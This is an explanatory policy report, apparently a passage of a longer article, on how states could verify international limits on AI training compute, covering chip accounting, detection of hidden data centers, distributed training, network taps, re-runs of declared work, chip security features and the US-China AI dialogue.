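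Even a 1% error in this inventory would matter, because 1% of 20.2 million is about 200,000 chips. If they were H100s, they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks. Analysts cannot come close to 1% accuracy now, since Epoch AI's range for smuggling into China alone is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide.

The problem becomes less serious if the world keeps making chips. According to Epoch, the amount of AI compute sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, so the old stock soon becomes a small share of the total. That would help a treaty meant to prevent any state from getting far ahead, but not one with a fixed limit on training, because a state could still exceed the limit with old chips.

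### Intelligence and whistleblowers

Intercepted messages and human sources can reveal what a building is for, which a photograph rarely can. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore treat satellite images as a supplement and rank national intelligence and whistleblower programmes among the main ways to find hidden sites, though they call the effectiveness of both programmes unclear. Other governments also cannot easily check a state's intelligence. A state accused on secret evidence would point out that most US agencies misjudged the purpose of Iraq's aluminium tubes.

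The chance that someone reports a secret site depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are. Suppose each person has a 0.2% chance of reporting it in a given year. With 500 people involved, the chance of at least one report that year is 63%, but with 50 it is about 10%. Rewards could raise these figures. Three whistleblowers shared $83 million for exposing the misuse of customers' money at the US bank Merrill Lynch, which agreed to a $415 million settlement in 2016. American law protected them, but an engineer in a closed state might be risking prison or worse. In Iraq, the most important defector, Hussein Kamel, did not leave until four years after inspections began.

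### How large a secret site could be

If a state does not deliberately hide its data centers, Koopmanschap and Barten expect outsiders to find most of those with 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. If it does, they cannot rule out a hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000, though they think hiding one near the upper end would be difficult. They put the ceiling at about a million chips, because roughly that many might remain untraced. They add that researchers have barely studied active concealment, so the range is mostly a judgement.

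AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence, has a higher estimate. A passage quoted in the discussion of its companion article, *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates that China could divert 0.1% to 1.4% (80% range) of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This assumes that China starts a year before the deal and that both governments act competently. The same discussion gives a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before any allowance for later detection. That many chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in two days.

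If 1.5 million is at most 1.4% of the total, the scenario's future world stock must be over 100 million H100-equivalents, several times the number of chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count. The project acknowledges that its members disagreed about the estimate. In the scenario, governments become very confident that there is no covert project only by 2040, with the help of better lie detectors and other new technology.

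Both estimates suggest that, before an agreement, a state could divert enough chips to break a limit of 10^26. They differ more on whether the state could keep those chips hidden.

### Combining three sources

Verifiers would use several sources at once. Suppose that in one year satellites have a 30% chance of finding a particular secret site, chip accounting 40% and human sources 50%. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. If the sources are independent, the chance that all three miss the site is

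0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21

so the chance that at least one finds it is 79%.

The sources are unlikely to be independent, because a state that hides its building well will probably control its paperwork and staff well too. Suppose the state is careful in half of all cases, and each source then has a 10% chance of finding the data center. In the other half, the chances are 50%, 70% and 90%. The averages are still 30%, 40% and 50%, but the combined chance falls to 63% overall and is 27% when the state is careful.

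False alarms reduce the chance of detection further. Suppose the country has 300 lawful sites that could be mistaken for a secret one, and each source wrongly flags 2% of them a year. Verifiers would then have about 18 false alarms a year and at most one correct alarm. They could check all 19 sites if the state allowed visits. If it did not, they might act only when two sources agree, as UN lawyers reportedly advise panels of experts to do. If the sources are independent, this rule would cut false alarms to about one every three years, but it would also lower the chance of detecting the secret site from 79% to 35%.

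The yearly chance of discovery also overstates the chance of a warning in time. If the risk of discovery is spread evenly over the year, 79% a year means only 46% during a run of 145 days and 6% during one of two weeks. With the two-source rule, the chance during the longer run is 16%. Verifiers would do better if they noticed a large site during construction, which can take years, but they are less likely to do so if the state installs the chips in an existing building.

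The number of visits a treaty allows is a political choice. In the nuclear test-ban talks of the early 1960s, the two sides proposed different numbers of inspections. War on the Rocks argues that neither number came from technical experts, and that each reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept. The treaty they signed in 1963 did not ban underground tests, the ones that required intrusive checks. Governments that cannot agree on visits to data centers could similarly ban only runs so large that satellites can find the sites.

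### Training spread over many sites

Searching for large buildings relies on the assumption that a large training run needs one, because its chips constantly exchange results. In distributed training, groups of chips at different sites work separately for longer between exchanges and compress the results they share.

Google trained its first Gemini models across several data centers. Scher and Thiergart cite public estimates that one of these runs used 12 to 19 groups of 4,096 chips, or roughly 49,000 to 78,000 in total. But Google has large sites and a fast private network, so this example shows only that a developer can split a run between a few big data centers.

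Training runs over the ordinary internet have been much smaller. One of the largest produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, whose results appeared in 2026. If its developers followed the common rule of thumb of 20 tokens (pieces of text) per parameter, training took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 1% of a 10^26 limit. The slow connections were not much of an obstacle at this scale. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the chips spent 94.5% of the time computing.

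Rahman, who also works at MIRI, used such results to simulate larger runs on very small sites with ordinary internet connections. At 10^25 FLOP, distributed training costs about three times as much as training in one place. Efficiency falls quickly at larger scales. The hardware would cost about $31 million for a 10^25 FLOP run and $3.8 billion for a 10^26 FLOP run, and the model from the larger run would be only as good as one from an ordinary run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. These figures extrapolate far beyond any distributed run so far. Rahman considers them mostly pessimistic about what a developer could achieve, and the methods are still improving.

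Larger sites would lose less efficiency. Scher and Thiergart consider dividing a run that needs 100,000 H100s among 20 sites with 5,000 each. They think a determined state could easily afford this if it raised the cost by 30%. Verifiers would then be looking for 20 sites of 6 MW, each too small for satellites to detect reliably, instead of one site of well over 100 MW.

More sites do give verifiers more chances to find one. If each of the 20 sites independently had a 5% chance of being discovered in a year, verifiers would have a 64% chance of finding at least one. But finding one would not necessarily lead them to the other 19. Rahman also doubts that verifiers could always prove that a site they had found was part of a larger run.

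MIRI would address this by regulating much smaller groups of chips. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), covers any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s. On their own, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, so the rule makes sense mainly as a precaution against pooling small clusters. Satellites could not detect a breach, because 16 chips draw about as much power as a few large ovens. Verifiers would depend almost entirely on chip records, financial investigations and informants.

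MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that a combination of methods makes it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep such an operation secret. This is plausible for a company that has to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips on the open market and hire people to install them, but less convincing for a government that makes its own chips and can imprison whistleblowers.

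Better algorithms make the search harder still. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to about a third each year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken roughly 1,000 in 2024. To keep covering the same abilities, a treaty would have to lower its compute limit at a similar rate. Within two years, the smallest site that verifiers had to find could shrink from 10 MW, which satellites can still identify, to about 1 MW, which is hard to tell apart from a hospital.

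## Checking that known data centers are not running banned training

A data center that outsiders have found and measured may still be breaking a limit on training. From outside, a site that answers users' questions with a finished model looks much like one training a new model, because both need the same chips, cooling and power lines. Power readings are also hard to convert into a number of operations. Baker and colleagues, most of them at the US research institute RAND, note that the share of an AI chip's capacity in use ranges from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the task, hardware and software. Testing a company's public products cannot rule out banned training, since a developer can keep a banned model for its own use.

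An operator that has declared a data center can still cheat by describing a banned run as something else or by leaving it out of its records. The table lists the main proposals for detecting such cheating. Its readiness column mostly follows the judgements of Baker and colleagues and of Scher and Thiergart.

| Check | What it measures | What it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluding weak sites | Number and type of chips | The hardware inventory | Possible now, with visits |
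| Limiting connections | Capacity of the cables leaving each group of chips | The site's wiring | Needs small changes to existing equipment |
| Recording network traffic | Data moving between chips or servers | Potentially models and customers' data | Analysis of the records is an unsolved problem |
| Re-running samples | Whether declared work gives the declared result | Models, data and code | Needs computers that both sides trust |
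| Power and other sensors | Total activity of the chips | How busy the site is | Needs new sensors and better methods |
| On-chip reporting | Code and data that each chip processes | Potentially everything, behind encryption | Current security features are probably too weak |
| Inspectors on site | Chips, cables, seals and what staff say | The site's layout and staff | Possible now |

### Limits on what the hardware can do

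Scher and Thiergart would start by ruling out data centers that could not support a large training run. The operator declares its equipment, and inspectors confirm that the site has only ordinary processors or too few AI chips to matter. That threshold is hard to set because a state could divide a run among several small sites.

At the remaining sites, verifiers could limit the bandwidth between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. The group could still serve users, because text from a finished model takes up little space, but groups that train a model together have to exchange very large updates. If the limit were 1 MB per second, the link could carry 250,000 tokens a second at four bytes per token. For a model with 72 billion parameters, one full exchange of updates at two bytes per parameter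 comes to 144 GB and would take 40 hours.

Compression weakens this limit. If the operator shrank the updates a hundredfold, each exchange would take 24 minutes, which might be fast enough for a training method with infrequent exchanges. Staff could also carry updates between groups on hard drives, so guards would have to control what people take in and out. Even an isolated group of 128 H100s, at the speed assumed earlier, could complete 10^24 FLOP of training in about seven and a half months, though 10^26 FLOP would take about 62 years. The method is therefore suited to enforcing a high limit on training compute, and only at sites that are supposed to run finished models.

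### Traffic records and random re-runs

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. The most informative place for one is next to an individual chip, but Baker and colleagues explain that this would mean modifying proprietary connections that carry about a terabyte a second. Links between servers are easier to tap and carry about a tenth as much, which is still enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. A tap could therefore keep only samples, and nobody has worked out how to prove from samples that the chips ran only the declared program.

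Verifiers could also repeat some of the declared work. Developers regularly save the partly trained model. An inspector can pick two consecutive saves at random, repeat the training between them, and check whether the result roughly matches the later save. This requires the model, the training data and the code, so the check would have to run on computers that neither side could use to steal them. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order".

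Suppose 5% of an operator's declared segments of work are false, and inspectors re-run 60 segments chosen at random. The chance that they pick at least one false segment is

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

As with fake server racks, the number of re-runs needed depends on the share of segments that are false and hardly at all on the size of the site. If only 1% are false, 60 re-runs have a 45% chance of including one, and inspectors would need about 300 for a 95% chance.

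This calculation assumes that a false segment always fails the re-run and that the operator cannot change its records after learning which segments the inspectors picked. It also assumes that the records are complete. This is the hardest condition to meet, because inspectors can only pick segments that appear in the records. Suppose an operator with 100,000 H100s used 10,000 of them for a secret run and recorded them as idle. All 60 re-runs would match the records, and the inspectors would miss the secret run.

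Verifiers therefore need a separate estimate of how much work the chips did in total. Baker and colleagues propose estimating this from power meters and other sensors on the chips. If the declared jobs seem unnecessarily slow, or the chips use more power than those jobs need, some work may be missing from the records. Such estimates have a margin of error, and at a large site an operator could hide a lot of work within it. A 10% margin could hide the secret run at the site with 100,000 chips, and a 1% margin would be enough at a site with a million.

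Even a record that accounts for every hour can be forged. An operator could join segments from two different training runs and present them as one. A re-run would expose this only if it included the join. With one join among 1,000 segments, 60 random re-runs have a 6% chance of including it. Baker and colleagues suggest applying tests that take little compute to every segment, such as checking whether the model's parameters change abruptly. An operator could also try subtler forgeries, such as training code that merely copies in finished parameters hidden in the data. Researchers have proposed defences against many of these tricks but have tested them only in limited experiments.

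### Reports from the chips and visits by people

The most direct evidence would come from the chips. A feature called secure boot makes a chip start only with approved software, which could then sign a record of the code and data used in each job. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets several parties run an agreed program on their secret data without revealing it to each other. Nvidia and Huawei have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, and the UK AI Security Institute used it in a pilot with Anthropic to test models confidentially.

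Such features are much harder to rely on when a hostile government owns the chip. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in this kind of security technology, across its own products and those of its competitor AMD. Engineers cannot repair most hardware flaws after the chip leaves the factory. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Inspectors can count chips, follow cables, install cameras and check seals, but they cannot see what the chips are computing. UN inspectors in Iraq visited the Al-Hakam plant but could not establish what its equipment had been for. Interviews might reveal more, because many people work on a large model. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, including 85 core contributors. A secret project would probably involve fewer people, all carefully chosen, and Baker and colleagues expect the number to fall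 as AI takes over more of the engineering.

### Three designs

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues listed ten verification methods and sorted them by how much access each needs. Three later designs show in more detail how the methods could fit together.

Baker and colleagues (2025) combine verification methods into six layers. Three are technical: security features in the chips, network taps, and power and other sensors. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer is meant to detect a violation without the others, so a state would have to defeat all six. However, Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until substantial research has been done. A government that wanted to start now would have only the three that rely on people, and their effectiveness is unclear.

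*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, distinguishes five families of agreements that states might want: sharing knowledge, sharing resources such as chips, pooling resources for a common goal, preparing for emergencies, and regulating AI, which includes limits on training. In their assessment, states cannot yet verify rules on data center computations but could after five years of serious effort. States would need simple, purpose-built monitoring hardware in the data centers, and one further data center, examined by both sides, where computations could be re-run confidentially. By contrast, states could already verify an agreement to share chips, provided the sender considers the risk of misuse tolerable.

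The third design is *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from 2026. It assumes that two rival governments will never trust each other's chips, since a manufacturer can hide a flaw that is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. It would work as follows:

1. A tap copies all data that enters or leaves a group of a few hundred AI chips. It computes hashes of the data, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the original.
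2. Only the hashes go to the verifier. The operator keeps the data and a list of what it contains.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a sealed computer room in its own data center.
4. In that room, separate computers belonging to the operator, the verifier and a third party re-run the work. A verdict leaves the room only if all three agree.

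An operator that deletes or rewrites its data can no longer produce data that matches the hashes. The operator also receives a copy of everything the verifier's devices send out, so it can confirm that they are not leaking its secrets. The two sides need to inspect only simple parts together, such as the glass splitters that copy the light in a cable. This approach seems more realistic for the United States and China than a chip or computer that both would have to trust. But it depends heavily on guards and wiring, because one hidden cable or radio link could bypass the tap.

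The design is also better at checking inference than training. Chips in training exchange so much data that the operator would have to put a whole cluster behind the taps, or the taps would have to sample very fast internal links. The draft proposes starting with inference and auditing finished models until the methods for training are ready. Such audits would come too late to stop a banned training run. The taps would still be useful at sites where operators claim to do only inference, because a few hundred chips cannot complete a very large run alone, and data for a joint run would have to pass through the taps.

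Frequent checks would also bring false alarms. According to the low-trust draft, 3,000 re-runs without a mismatch would show with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of the recorded work was false. But if one honest re-run in 10,000 failed for technical reasons, 3,000 a day would produce a false alarm about every three days. A commenter on the draft objects that a cheater could hide violations among such errors until the verifiers stopped taking the alarms seriously. The draft does not say how to tell an error from a violation, only that both sides must agree on a procedure beforehand. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of steps, from a request for clarification to a temporary shutdown of the suspect chips.

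### What developers have tested

The low-trust system has not been built, but prototypes exist for some of its parts. Re-runs are difficult partly because two AI chips can round numbers differently and give slightly different answers. The draft's author has reproduced the exact arithmetic of a small language model, Qwen3 4B, in software. This suggests that inspectors could repeat inference exactly without identical hardware, if the operator records details such as how many requests it processed together. The work does not show the same for training, where results depend on every earlier step.

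The engineering firm Amodo Design has begun experimenting with memory wiping. A verifier fills a machine's memory with random data and then asks for pieces of it without warning. If the machine returns them correctly and fast enough, it has no room left for a hidden model. The draft estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of chips, and hours for its drives.

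Hausenloy and Li have demonstrated an AI inspector that classifies jobs as training or inference from readings such as power use, memory and temperature. Scher and Thiergart doubt that such simple readings would be reliable against a government trying to disguise a training run.

A more distant alternative is the zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing the data. One system needed 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. That is extremely slow, but it may be fast enough for random checks. At that rate, 100 A100s could check about 11,000 requests a day at a site with 200,000 chips.

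The test most relevant to an embargo would have a skilled team try to run undeclared work on monitored chips and smuggle out the result. The draft lists this test as future work.

### The checks at three levels of access

If a state lets nobody in, almost none of these checks are possible. Outsiders can use only the methods for finding hidden sites, such as satellites and informants. Harack and colleagues consider these methods useful for seeing the broad shape of a state's investments but of limited use for checking compliance with rules on computations. A limit on the size of training runs is then nearly unverifiable, while a ban on owning the chips is easier to check.

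Chips that work only with a current licence, like those in Congressman Bill Foster's planned bill, are a partial exception. The verifier could withhold the licence from chips not shown to comply with the rules, even in a country that admits no inspectors. But Baker and colleagues expect serious difficulties in making such a lock tamper-proof, and it would not affect chips already sold or made in the target state.

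Inspectors could do much more with access to data centers in third countries. In a Malaysian data center with Chinese customers, they could count chips, limit connections and install taps if the host government and the operator agreed. The US government could make such measures a condition of the licences it has required since November 2026. The exemption for recommender systems would be an obvious place to start, because it depends on what the chips are doing. These checks would cover a large share of the compute available to Chinese firms, since foreign data centers supply over a third of it in ChinaTalk's estimate. But customers who did not want foreigners to re-run their code could move the work to China, where the checks would not apply.

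With limited reciprocal access, rivals would open some of their sites to each other. The United States and China, for example, might admit inspectors to commercial data centers but not to military ones. The two countries could begin with chip counts, limited connections and interviews, and add taps and re-runs when the technology was ready. These checks would make a banned run difficult at the open sites, but a closed military site with 10,000 H100s could still break a limit of 10^26 FLOP. The low-trust design has the same gap, since it covers only the chips behind its taps, and its author accepts that somebody must track all the others.

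Both governments would also worry about spying and about giving an enemy a list of targets. Despite the second worry, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were during the Cold War, as Baker and colleagues point out. Baker and colleagues also suggest that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as itself a violation. Verifiers would then not have to prove what happened inside a closed building, although, as in Iran, a state might have reasons to keep them out other than hiding banned training.

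Most of this work assumes that governments want verification to succeed. Scher and Thiergart assume "substantial political will", and the favourable rating from Harack and colleagues depends on five years of serious effort. Harack and colleagues make four pessimistic assumptions, for example that training over many small sites will work well and that treaties may have to cover military secrets, but none of the four is that a state refuses to let the equipment in. The low-trust draft likewise plans for a hostile, well-funded state, but one that has signed an agreement and accepted the taps. It also assumes that the state wants to avoid being caught cheating, which a state under an embargo it never accepted may not care about.

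### The US-China dialogue on AI

The United States and China have discussed AI risks since 2023, with modest results. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Chinese delegates at a 2024 meeting in Switzerland dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the newspaper that China naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. That November, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in further talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

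In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, the U.S. and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House expected a meeting by November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which use different names for the dialogue but are otherwise much the same. In both, the two sides agree to exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither quoted passage mentions inspections, verification or limits on training.

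In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Sharing testing methods would not by itself let either country test the other's models or enter its data centers.

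Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* also expected a way to report incidents, but no comprehensive agreement on AI. Chris McGuire, the former US official, thought the September summit's results might be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. In May, Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI research center in Washington, had told the Los Angeles Times that US policymakers gave almost no support to formal talks with China on AI governance.

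An incident channel relies on each government to report its own problems, so it gives the other government no way to check a data center. It could still create some of the contacts that verification would need. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably assign technical staff to the task. He added that whether the channel survives would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.
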